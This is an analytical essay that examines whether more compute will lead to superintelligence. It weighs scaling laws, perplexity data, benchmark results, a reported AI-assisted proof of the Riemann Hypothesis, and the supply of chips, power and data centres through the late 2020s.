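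The effect of definitions on forecasts is well documented. Sarma and colleagues point out that in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the date for automating every occupation was 69 years later than the date for machines that can do every task. It is much harder to show that anyone changes a definition to avoid being held to a failed forecast. Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in 2025, according to a CNBC headline in Lockwood's notes, and he has since given dates for superintelligence instead. He may have had good reasons, since "AGI" is vague, but forecasts of superintelligence are no easier to check.

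## Would enough computing power produce superintelligence?

The record of past forecasts can't settle whether data centres will lead to ASI, so the argument's premises need testing directly. Premise 1 is that ASI is physically possible, and premise 2 is that capability will keep rising with compute until it reaches ASI. The evidence for premise 1 is strong, but people often cite it for premise 2 as well, which it does little to support.

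### The 20-watt brain

Shane Legg, the Google DeepMind co-founder, made the physical argument in a company podcast by comparing a brain with a data centre. A brain weighs less than two kilograms, runs on about 20 watts and sends signals at about 30 metres a second. A large data centre weighs thousands of tonnes, may draw 200 megawatts and sends signals at close to the speed of light. Its circuits also have the advantage in frequency that Bostrom pointed out. The data centre is therefore ahead by a factor of about a million or more in size, power, speed and frequency. Legg concludes that human intelligence can't be the upper limit of what is possible.

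He is surely right about that. The human brain had to fit through a birth canal and run on whatever food people could find. It would be a strange coincidence if the best possible mind also met those restrictions.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg co-wrote, adds several advantages of digital minds and also discusses the obstacles. Anyone with the hardware can copy an AI exactly, including everything it has learned, and thousands of copies can pool their experience. More compute also lets an AI think faster, consider more things in parallel and hold more in its working memory, whereas a person gains much less from a faster computer.

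The comparison with the brain doesn't show that present methods can exceed human intelligence. A data centre that uses 200 megawatts to mine cryptocurrency has the same physical advantages over a brain but isn't intelligent. The brain's power use of 20 watts also counts against the idea that AI is held back by a lack of power. If a data centre with ten million times that power still can't learn some things that a teenager learns in an afternoon, the brain must be using a better method.

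A digital mind may even lack some human abilities because it is so fast. Genewein and colleagues discuss a suggestion by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence that people form deep abstractions because they can take in and pass on so little information. A machine that can read several books in seconds has less need to summarise the world, so it might never learn to do so the way people do.

The theoretical limit of intelligence is also far above human level. The mathematical agent AIXI achieves the best possible average performance over all tasks that a computer could pose, with simpler tasks counting for more. No computer can run AIXI, but better AI systems can approximate it more closely. Genewein and colleagues treat intelligence as a continuum from today's systems to this limit, and they see no reason for progress to stop at human level. Few experts dispute premise 1, and hardly any of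 the researchers in the Cybernews poll thought AGI was impossible.

### What scaling laws predict

The best quantitative case for premise 2 comes from scaling laws. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. A language model predicts the next token, a word or a fragment of one, and its error measures how badly it does so on average. They found that the error L followed this formula closely:

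L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. The other two terms are the reducible error, which shrinks as the model and the data grow. In the original fit, E was 1.69, α was 0.34 and β was 0.28.

Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so a developer with more compute has to divide it between a bigger model and more text. The best split of ten times the compute is about 2.8 times the parameters and 3.5 times the data. With that split, reducible error is proportional to

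C^(−αβ/(α+β)) = C^(−0.154),

where C is compute. Since 10^(−0.154) is about 0.70, ten times the compute cuts reducible error by about 30%.

In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI refitted the formula to data from the original paper's graphs and got exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37. On their fit, ten times the compute cuts the reducible error by about 34%. Halving that error takes about 50 times the compute, compared with about 90 times on the original fit.

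Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed a DeepMind model four times its size that had used about the same compute, because the larger model had been trained on too little text. According to the original formula, Chinchilla's error is about 1.94, of which 1.69 can't be removed by adding parameters or data. Ten times the compute would reduce the error to about 1.86.

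The formula doesn't predict what a model can do at 1.86 that it couldn't do at 1.94, so it can't show whether the difference is large in practice. The formula has also become less relevant to how companies train AI. Genewein and colleagues report that later stages of training, in which models practise tasks and learn from the results, have begun to use as much compute as the initial training on text, or more.

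### Why lower error doesn't translate into a stated ability

Error is an average over all the tokens in a text, most of which are easy to predict. A model that gets slightly better at punctuation could lower its error as much as one that learns to find the crucial step in a proof. Small, steady improvements can also make an ability seem to appear suddenly, if people measure only whether whole jobs succeed. For example, if a job has 1,000 steps and a mistake in any of them ruins it, an AI that gets each step right 99% of the time will almost never succeed. At 99.9%, it will succeed 37% of the time, and at 99.99%, 90% of the time.

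Language models are trained to predict human text, and a model could in principle become excellent at this without having ideas that nobody has written down. Perhaps predicting a physics paper well enough requires understanding the physics better than its author did, but a scaling law can't show whether it does.

The best data on how error and abilities have changed together now comes from OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It gives the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models, which is the same kind of error as L, measured on internal company code that the models had not seen in training. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, each figure can be converted into the typical probability that the model gave to the actual next token.

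| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Reasoning step by step to good effect |
| Recent models | Below 0.80 | Above 45% | "Transformative" abilities in hacking and mathematics |
| An internal model | About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
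| Next expected level | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

Going from chatting to doing research mathematics took a rise of only ten percentage points in the typical probability. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at the next level but doesn't know what they will be. He also writes that it wasn't clear beforehand that the earlier ones would appear where they did. The series is therefore good evidence that lower error tends to bring new abilities, but it can't show at what level ASI would arrive, or whether such a level exists.

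OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ" and proposes industry limits tied to it. But Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and is far more capable. Nearly all the progress between them must have come from later stages of training and from models that reason at length before answering. OpenAI acknowledges that such reasoning greatly increases capability without lowering perplexity. The scores began to improve quickly again only with GPT-5.3.

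Mowshowitz adds that Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, suspects the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could have affected the scores. Different companies' scores aren't generally comparable, as Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman says in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. To make a comparison possible, Microsoft tested one of its own models on OpenAI's data with OpenAI's tokens, and it scored 0.819. A low score also doesn't guarantee that a model's answers are right, as Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) argue in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*.

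### Biological anchors

To get from compute to a date, a forecaster needs to know how much compute is enough. Ajeya Cotra's "bio anchors" report of 2020, whose underestimate of algorithmic progress spoiled its dates, took the answer from biology. Her method has four steps:

1. Estimate how much calculation a brain does. Cotra used a central figure of about 10^15 FLOP per second, and assumed that an AI able to transform the economy would need about ten times as much to run.
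2. Estimate how much compute it would take to train such an AI, using several comparisons, or anchors. A person grows up in about a billion seconds, so one anchor is 10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP. Another is all the calculation in the nervous systems of our ancestors over the whole of evolution, about 10^41 FLOP. The anchors in between start from an artificial network about as powerful as a brain and estimate how much training it would need.
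3. Give each anchor a weight, to get a range of probabilities for the compute required.
4. Estimate how quickly compute will get cheaper, methods will get more efficient and budgets will grow, and find the year in which developers can afford it.

Cotra's median forecast was around 2050, which she later moved to about 2040. The anchors range over 17 orders of magnitude, so the date depends heavily on how she weighted them. Developers had passed the lifetime anchor of 10^24 FLOP by 2023 without producing AGI. Cotra had expected this and had given that anchor very little weight, because artificial networks need much more data than children do.

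A more basic problem is that the method assumes premise 2. Cotra assumes that if an AI has as much compute as a brain and enough training, researchers using broadly familiar methods will get brain-like abilities out of it, though her report left a 10% chance that none of the anchors would be enough. The method is a reasonable way to estimate a date for someone who already accepts premise 2, but it isn't an argument for that premise.

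### What benchmarks show about 2025 and 2026

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Epoch AI found that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. GPT-5 mini ranked fifth among the models Epoch tracked when it was released in August 2025, but progress has been so fast that it has since fallen to 91st, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5 mini*.

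This acceleration is often taken as proof that scaling works. Yet in a separate analysis of four measures of capability, Epoch AI found that three had accelerated and that the cause seemed to be reasoning models. These were a new method when OpenAI introduced them in 2024. They do use a great deal of compute, but developers had plenty of compute before and weren't using it in this way. More recently, METR found that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason for the acceleration in Anthropic's progress, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

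Reasoning can also be an expensive way to improve an AI's performance. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* describes experiments in which an AI attempts the same problem many times and succeeds if any attempt is correct. Over most of the range, each extra percentage point on a benchmark multiplied the cost by about the same factor, so costs grew exponentially with the score. The approach is practical only where someone can cheaply check which attempt is correct.

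METR's time horizons suggest faster progress, but the longest ones are hard to measure. METR needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't, and it has nearly run out of tasks that the best models can't do. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. How long the tasks take people is also uncertain. In the version of the test that METR (2026) published in January, people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had estimated the times for the rest.

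METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), relying on a report by The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. But the models did badly at work that takes judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff didn't find any of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

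Critics say that even the tasks AI does well are unlike real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR acknowledges. In the tasks, a computer marks the results, the AI doesn't have to deal with anyone else, resources are rarely short, and mistakes seldom do much harm.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares benchmark extrapolations with results from real work, using data that Google and OpenAI have published on tasks their staff gave to AI. At 80% success, he puts the time horizon at about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous or impossible requests. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives horizons 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

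Part of the gap arises because METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist who knows the code may be up to ten times faster. That still leaves a factor of three or four unexplained. Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. If Naam is right, waiting for a few more doublings won't close the gap.

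The most dramatic recent result is on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games that come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, its paper reported a top AI score of 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that uses features designed by OpenAI, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The software with OpenAI's features preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on earlier work. With this software, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical successful human player on 96% of levels.

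Sceptics had expected AI to struggle with unfamiliar games for much longer, so this result is strong evidence that present methods can learn new things quickly. But both conditions used the same model, with no extra training compute. A better way of handling its memory raised the score by 37 points. The foundation doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

### The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

Mathematics is where AI has come closest to surpassing the best humans. Reports conflict on whether Levent Alpöge and Claude have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, mostly because journalists wrote them at different times. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*, written just after the announcement on 20 November, says Alpöge's peers had yet to check the proof. The next day, two organisations behind Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, certified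 the proof as correct.

International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was the Riemann Hypothesis. Several programs then verified the argument, which runs to about 17 million lines. For the proof to be wrong, all of those programs would have to contain unnoticed bugs, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. These checks cover only the original hypothesis, not the more general version that Alpöge also claims to have proved.

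The hypothesis is almost certainly proved, though nobody fully understands the proof yet. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the million-dollar prize, hasn't decided whether to award it. Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, has written a draft proof of more than 900 pages without AI, but he says it is far from ready.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes Alpöge's announcement, which describes what he and Claude each contributed. Alpöge says he had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simpler setting and found the right way to carry them over. He says Claude then "far outpaced" him and suggested a central step that he expects to astonish other mathematicians. The work therefore needed a very good mathematician to choose the direction, but the AI contributed more than calculation.

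This matters for premise 2 because sceptics have long argued that language models can only recombine what people have already written. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March that people prize the Riemann Hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to require a new kind of mathematics or an unknown connection between two areas. If that expectation was right, present methods can produce new ideas, at least in mathematics.

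Other results suggest that Claude's proof wasn't a one-off. In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. One claimed to prove a weaker version of the Riemann Hypothesis, a result mathematicians already considered worthy of a Fields Medal, the subject's highest honour. According to Boursorama's *Un modèle mystérieux d'OpenAI réalise des avancées en mathématiques*, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 open problems, and fewer than one in ten led to a published group of results. Solving 370 open problems would be an extraordinary record for a human mathematician, even with 3,600 failures.

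Some of OpenAI's claims about mathematics deserve caution. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the computer-checked version of OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem doesn't match the accompanying paper, although it is probably valid. OpenAI also says its model has partly solved another Millennium Prize problem, on Yang–Mills theory, but it has kept the 1,147-page proof private while physicists examine it.

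Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, thinks that the methods behind the Riemann proof should generalise to anything "you can definitely test", including the work of improving AI. Understanding AI raises the possibility that the ability doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and programming. Both could be partly right. People can test whether a change improves an AI model's score, but it is much harder to test a decision about which research is worth doing. Alexandr Wang's claim that only know-how, plumbing and experimentation remain leaves out the judgment needed for such decisions, and METR's latest tasks suggest that the models still lack it.

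### The argument that new methods are needed

A growing number of researchers think the big laboratories' language models are a dead end and want new designs, according to The Decoder. Yann LeCun has made this case for years. In one of his arguments, he compares a large language model with a four-year-old, who has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in something like 10^14 bytes through the eyes. That is about as much data as the text used to train the model, yet the child understands the physical world far better. LeCun concludes that text alone will never be enough and that AI needs to learn an internal model of the world, for example from video, and use it to plan.

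Developers already train their models on images and video as well as text, which is the usual reply to the objection that models learn only from text. This doesn't explain why a child learns so much more from the same amount of data.

LeCun has also argued that language models can't produce long chains of reasoning, because each token carries a small risk of error and the risks accumulate. This argument now looks weak, because models can notice and correct their mistakes, and Claude's 17-million-line proof is a very long chain. But Claude had the proof checker Lean to catch its errors. The problem LeCun describes may remain in tasks that have no such checker, such as writing a business plan or conducting a diplomatic negotiation.

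Ilya Sutskever, who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, helped to start the era of scaling as a co-founder of OpenAI. In late 2025, he told Dwarkesh Patel that this era was ending. He didn't believe that a hundred times more scale would transform everything, and said that progress would again depend on research. His main reason was that models generalise much worse than people do. He compared them with a student who becomes excellent at competitive programming by practising for 10,000 hours. Another student who does well after only 100 hours will probably have the better career. He said that today's models are a more extreme version of the first student, because companies train them on every kind of problem that appears in the tests.

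Sutskever thinks superintelligence is possible and expects a machine that learns as well as a person within five to 20 years, but he rejects the idea that more compute and the present methods will produce it. The strongest evidence against this view is GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, because Astra had to learn each game as it played. The judgment tasks and the figures from Google and OpenAI support him.

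Google DeepMind's own researchers largely agree with him on this. Genewein and colleagues, including Legg, report a "relatively broad consensus" that the current recipe isn't enough for human-level AGI. They think AI still needs nearly unlimited memory, the ability to keep learning after training, and more reliable decision-making. They expect these to extend today's methods, and researchers are working hard on all of them. Supporters of scaling can also cite AI researcher Rich Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argued that general methods that exploit more compute have repeatedly beaten designs based on human knowledge.

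Sutton's lesson is a good guide to which methods succeed, but somebody still has to invent them. Genewein and colleagues give chess as an example. Searching through more moves alone fails, because the number of possible moves grows too quickly for any computer. Chess programs became superhuman when they had both fast computers and good ways of deciding which moves to ignore.

Premise 2 is probably false if it means that the methods of late 2026 need only more compute to reach ASI. A looser version that allows for the kind of improvements researchers have been making every year is much more plausible, but it implies that data centres aren't the only thing missing.

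### Could many copies of an AGI amount to ASI?

Genewein and colleagues think that more computing power might be most of what is needed to get from AGI to artificial superintelligence (ASI). They define AGI as a system about as intelligent as the median person. They say an ASI would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and do so at least ten times faster.

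Proponents argue that if a company can run one AGI, then with enough compute it can run millions or billions of them, each thinking far faster than a person. They find it hard to deny that this would be a step from AGI to ASI, even if no single copy were cleverer than a human. On this view, reaching ASI depends on whether companies can keep scaling for long enough.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. If that trend continues for a decade, effective compute would be about ten billion times as large, and anyone who can run one copy of an AI today could then run more copies than there are people.

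A billion copies of an average person couldn't prove the Riemann Hypothesis by working faster. Human organisations can do things that no individual can, partly because their members know different things and notice one another's mistakes. Copies of the same model might all miss the same point. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much identical models can gain from working together.

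The argument is much stronger if each copy is already an excellent scientist. The first AGI will probably be superhuman at some things, as today's models are at mathematics, and each copy could specialise by learning from different experience. A billion copies of such an AGI might well meet even this definition of ASI. The step from AGI to ASI therefore depends on how good the first AGI is, and extra compute can't fully make up for a poor one.

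### What could slow progress or stop it

Genewein and colleagues list seven possible obstacles on the way from AGI to ASI, with a reply to each, and say it is still an open question how much any of them will matter. The table shows their obstacles and replies, and the last column adds an assessment of whether more compute would be enough to make each reply work, as premise 2 requires.

| Obstacle | Reply | Is more compute enough? |
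|---|---|---|
| High-quality training data runs out | AI can generate data through simulation, practice and play against itself; new methods may need less | Partly, where a simulator or a checker exists |
| Scaling demands too much money, energy and hardware | AI earns money and makes itself more efficient; companies build more infrastructure | No, it also needs revenue and supplies |
| Neural networks can't reach AGI | Researchers will extend or replace them, perhaps with AI's help | No, it needs new ideas |
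| Research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out | Better AI will choose better experiments and need fewer of them | Partly, if AI becomes good at research |
| AI learns human concepts and can't form its own | Groups of AIs may go beyond human level anyway; AI may learn by interacting with the world | Partly, though a new method may be necessary |
| Nobody can evaluate a superhuman AI well enough to improve it | AI can create tests and help people to give feedback | No, this is still unsolved |
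| Governments or companies slow AI down deliberately | Competition may override the pressure to slow down | No, this is a political matter |

A shortage of data could become a problem as training runs grow. Genewein and colleagues report that the compute used in the largest runs has grown about fourfold a year. Under the original Chinchilla scaling law, making the best use of that compute requires about 2.1 times as much data each year. People don't write twice as much good text each year, and one estimate is that the supply will run out later this decade.

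AI can make its own data, but training a model naively on its own output tends to make it worse. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, avoided this by playing against itself, using extra calculation to find better moves than its first choices, and learning from those moves. This worked because the rules of chess determine who has won. In mathematics, a proof checker can determine whether a proof is correct, which helps explain why AI has improved so quickly there. There is no equivalent checker for good management or good taste in research.

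Evaluation is a closely related problem, and I think an important one. An AI improves through feedback on which of its attempts were better. Once it surpasses its teachers, they can no longer give that feedback reliably. The proposed solution is for AI to design the tests, and METR's recent trial is some of the first evidence on whether it can. METR's staff found none of the AI's designs useful, which is discouraging, although models have gone from hopeless to excellent at other tasks within a year or two.

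Pachocki hopes for something similar in AI research. He thinks models could, as soon as 2027, produce an avalanche of fundamental advances in training, as they have in mathematics. That would satisfy the weaker version of premise 2, in which compute only has to take AI far enough to improve itself. He admits that deep learning relies more on experiments than mathematics does, but notes that its researchers have often missed simple insights for years.

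Even an AI with excellent judgment would have to wait for experiments to finish and for factories to make its chips. Genewein and colleagues reply that a more capable AI would need fewer experiments and could simulate some of them. Simulation should work well where scientists already understand the laws involved, as in much of engineering, but it will work less well in fields such as ecology or medicine, where a simulation can only be as good as the observations behind it. A data centre can't make a forest grow faster, so an AI could be superhuman at mathematics for many years before it was far better than the best ecologists.

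## Can the data centres, chips and power be supplied?

Premise 4, that companies will build the data centres, is the easiest part of the argument to check, because building sites, chip sales and company accounts are at least partly visible. A shortage of chips or power would mainly affect the forecast dates, so the important question is how long each shortage would delay construction.

### How much exists now

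AI chips differ so much in speed that analysts count them in H100 equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of the H100, a chip that Nvidia released in 2022. The world had about 2.4 million of these units in March 2024, according to a New York Times article by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues. By the summer of 2026, it had about 20 million, and Epoch AI projects about 200 million by the end of 2028.

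That projection continues a steady trend. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Growth was faster in 2023, at roughly sixfold a year. It may have slowed further since, but the apparent slowdown isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a pause between two generations of chips.

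The record for computing power at a single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee now holds the record, and Epoch AI put its power capacity at about 946 megawatts in September. A site that Huawei runs in Inner Mongolia has about 7% as much computing power.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% early in 2024. The first four spent over $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Not all of this spending is for AI, but most of it goes on chips and the buildings that house them.

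Estimates of how much electricity data centres use now are similar, but forecasts for 2030 differ by more than a factor of two. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the industry, puts the average draw of all the world's data centres in 2025 at 64 GW, about as much as Germany uses. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites the International Energy Agency's figure of 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, a thousand gigawatt-hours each) for the year, an average of 55 GW. Satariano and colleagues report a forecast that the 64 GW will quadruple to about 256 GW by the end of 2030, while the agency projects 950 TWh for that year, an average of 108 GW.

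### Power and grid connections

Developers can usually build a data centre faster than a power company can connect it to the grid. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) estimates that, on current trends, training one of the largest models in 2030 will need 4 to 16 GW of power, which is four to 17 times the capacity of Colossus 2.

All of OpenAI's computing capacity drew about 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. If it keeps tripling every year, it will reach about 17 GW by the end of 2027. A single training run gets only part of a company's capacity, because the rest is used for customers and other research, but at that rate, runs of several gigawatts would be possible well before 2030.

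Bengio and colleagues think that a lack of energy probably won't stop compute from growing this decade. Power companies in the United States are adding supply, and operators can link data centres in different regions, so no single place has to power a whole training run. According to the report, these efforts are likely to be enough for runs of about 10 GW, which is well above the bottom of the range for 2030 but well below the top.

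Companies that can't wait years for a grid connection generate their own electricity on site, as SoftBank plans to do in Ohio. This shortens the wait but doesn't end it, because gas turbines have long waiting lists too. Other companies move to where power is still available. *Ricardo Semler on the prisoner's dilemma on data centers* (2026) reports an estimate by the property firm JLL that 77% of data centres in the pipeline are moving to "frontier" markets, such as north-east Louisiana and the area east of Columbus, Ohio, because the traditional markets are running out of generating capacity. A missing grid connection can therefore delay a particular site by years but the industry as a whole by much less.

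### Chips, packaging and memory

Manufacturers make an AI chip by joining a processor to stacks of very fast memory, a step called advanced packaging. A shortage of processors, memory or packaging capacity delays chip production, even if the other two are plentiful.

New factories can't relieve a chip shortage quickly. Bengio and colleagues report that a chip factory takes three to five years to build, so one begun now would open between late 2029 and late 2031. Until then, nearly all the chips companies install will have to come from factories that already exist or are under construction.

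Even so, the report concludes that there will probably be enough chips for the largest models to keep growing at current rates until 2030, provided investment holds up. One reason is that an AI company can grow faster than the chip industry by taking a larger share of its output. The report cites an estimate that a single company owns between 10% and 40% of the world's data-centre AI chips at any one time. Taking a larger share leaves fewer chips for others, and it can't go on for long, because a company that went from 20% of the world's chips to 80% would have doubled its share only twice.

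The report also estimates that existing trends would allow a training run in 2030 with 100,000 times the compute of GPT-4, whereas continuing current growth would require 10,000 times. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and at that rate the tenfold margin would last about 17 months.

Computing power can also grow faster than the number of chips. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, which was 65% more than in the previous quarter. The total computing power of the TPUs shipped doubled, because the newer ones are faster. Epoch AI also found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for raw calculation grew only 2.6-fold. Running agents depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips, which measures of raw calculation don't include.

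Memory could still become the worst shortage. In *Datacenters 2027*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) of SemiAnalysis write that memory and processors may replace buildings and power as the industry's main limit in 2027 and 2028. Finished data centres with working power would then be partly empty.

Chinese companies' access to chips is limited largely by politics, because American export controls keep the best ones from them. At the end of 2025 they had the equivalent of about 1.16 million H100s, not counting smuggled chips and computing power used abroad, the two obvious ways around the controls. Satariano and colleagues quote an analyst at SemiAnalysis who expects the American lead in data centres to grow for another four to five years, until China makes its own chips in large numbers.

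### Construction, and the dispute over 2027

Forecasters disagree publicly about how much data-centre capacity the industry can build in a single year. SemiAnalysis forecast that the world would add 43 GW in 2027. Brad Gerstner, an investor at Altimeter, called that figure too aggressive on a podcast and said he expected about 25 GW, based on a "hunch". In October, SemiAnalysis raised its forecast to more than 50 GW.

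In reply, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues use pictures of building sites to count more than 24 GW at 40 campuses due for completion in 2027. Most of these campuses are more than half finished and already have cooling and electrical equipment installed outside. They are a small part of several hundred sites at an advanced stage, and a total of about 60 GW is under construction. For Gerstner to be right, nearly everything beyond the 40 campuses would have to slip into 2028, or many of the 40 would have to be late.

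This forecast is much better evidence than a hunch, but it isn't conclusive. SemiAnalysis sells the data behind it and repeatedly promotes subscriptions in the article. The firm therefore has a commercial reason to defend its number, but also to get it right, since subscribers can compare each forecast with what companies build. It admits that workers fail to turn up, equipment arrives late and developers announce timetables they can't meet, and says its model allows for these problems. But 50 GW in one year is about as much as the world had built in total by the end of 2024, and no model has been tested on a year like that.

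The cost of such a year is another reason for doubt. Satariano and colleagues report industry estimates that an advanced AI data centre costs $40 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, including chips. At that price, fifty gigawatts would cost $2 trillion to $3 trillion. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (in Italian) reports a Bank of America estimate that the biggest data-centre companies could spend up to $1.163 trillion in 2027. Gerstner's 25 GW would cost $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion, which is closer to that estimate.

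The comparison is rough because companies spread the cost of a site over several years, other firms build too, and some of the new capacity will be ordinary data centres that cost less. SpaceX alone plans to spend $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, a Ukrainian summary of Financial Times reporting. Both sides could be partly right if developers finish 50 GW of buildings and fill only part of them with chips that year.

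Fitzgerald reports that in October Microsoft cut its expected capital expenditure for 2026 from $175 billion to $170 billion because outside developers were late in delivering capacity. Developers try to save time by assembling data centres from factory-made modules, which need fewer workers on site. If Gerstner is right and the missing 25 GW arrives in 2028, the dispute is about a delay of roughly one year.

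### Local opposition

In July 2026, New York became the first American state to impose a moratorium on data centres. It lasts a year and covers only very large ones, although some activists wanted a complete ban. *FP! Week In Review #41*, from the strongly pro-building newsletter Faster, Please!, quotes a warning from JPMorgan that the backlash is "real—and becoming financially material". The newsletter expects that data centres will still be built if the economic case stays strong, but more slowly and at greater cost.

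A moratorium in one state seems likely to have only a limited effect. A developer who has already bought land in New York may be delayed by a year, but one who hasn't can build in another state. SemiAnalysis also argues that moratoria matter less than people think. But opponents elsewhere have similar complaints about electricity prices, water and the environment, and data centres became an issue in the November midterm elections. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States, according to Epoch AI, so moratoria across the country would be much harder to avoid than one state's.

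### Son's figures for ASI

Masayoshi Son is one of the few people who have said how much infrastructure ASI would take. In 2024, he put the requirement at 400 GW, 200 million chips and $9 trillion, as Techzine's *Nine trillion dollar investment in ‘Super-AI’ isn’t that much, says SoftBank CEO* reported. His more recent forecast of 3,000 GW by 2040 is for all AI, not just ASI.

| | Son in 2024, for ASI | Son in 2026, for all AI by 2040 | The build-out so far |
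|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 400 GW | 3,000 GW | 64 GW in 2025, for all data centres |
| Chips | 200 million | No figure reported | About 20 million H100 equivalents in mid-2026 |
| Cost | $9 trillion in total | About $5 trillion a year | $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, for four companies |
| Cost per GW | $22.5 billion | Unclear | $40 billion to $60 billion |

The 2024 estimate works out at

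400 GW ÷ 200 million = 2 kilowatts per chip,

$9 trillion ÷ 200 million = $45,000 per chip.

Two kilowatts is reasonable for a powerful chip and its share of the cooling. The price now looks too low. At $40 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, 400 GW would cost $16 trillion to $24 trillion.

At SemiAnalysis' rate of 50 GW a year, building 400 GW would take eight years. If the industry started in January 2027, it would finish at the end of 2034, just before 2035, the year Son gives for ASI. At Gerstner's 25 GW a year, it would take 16 years. Both calculations assume that every new data centre in the world counts towards the 400 GW, including those built for purposes other than AI, such as streaming films.

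Techzine describes Son's 400 GW as more than the United States generates. That appears to be wrong, though not by much. Semler puts 25 GW at 5% of the country's generation, which implies an average of 500 GW, so 400 GW is about 80% of American generation.

The number of chips seems much easier to reach, since Epoch AI's projection for the end of 2028 is also 200 million. But that projection is in H100 equivalents, which Satariano and colleagues sometimes simply call "chips", while Son was presumably counting physical chips. The two units can differ a lot. Broadcom's 800,000 TPUs, for example, counted as 2 million H100 equivalents, or 2.5 each. If Son's chips were like those, he would need 500 million H100 equivalents. With the total doubling every nine months, the world would have that many about a year later, around the end of 2029.

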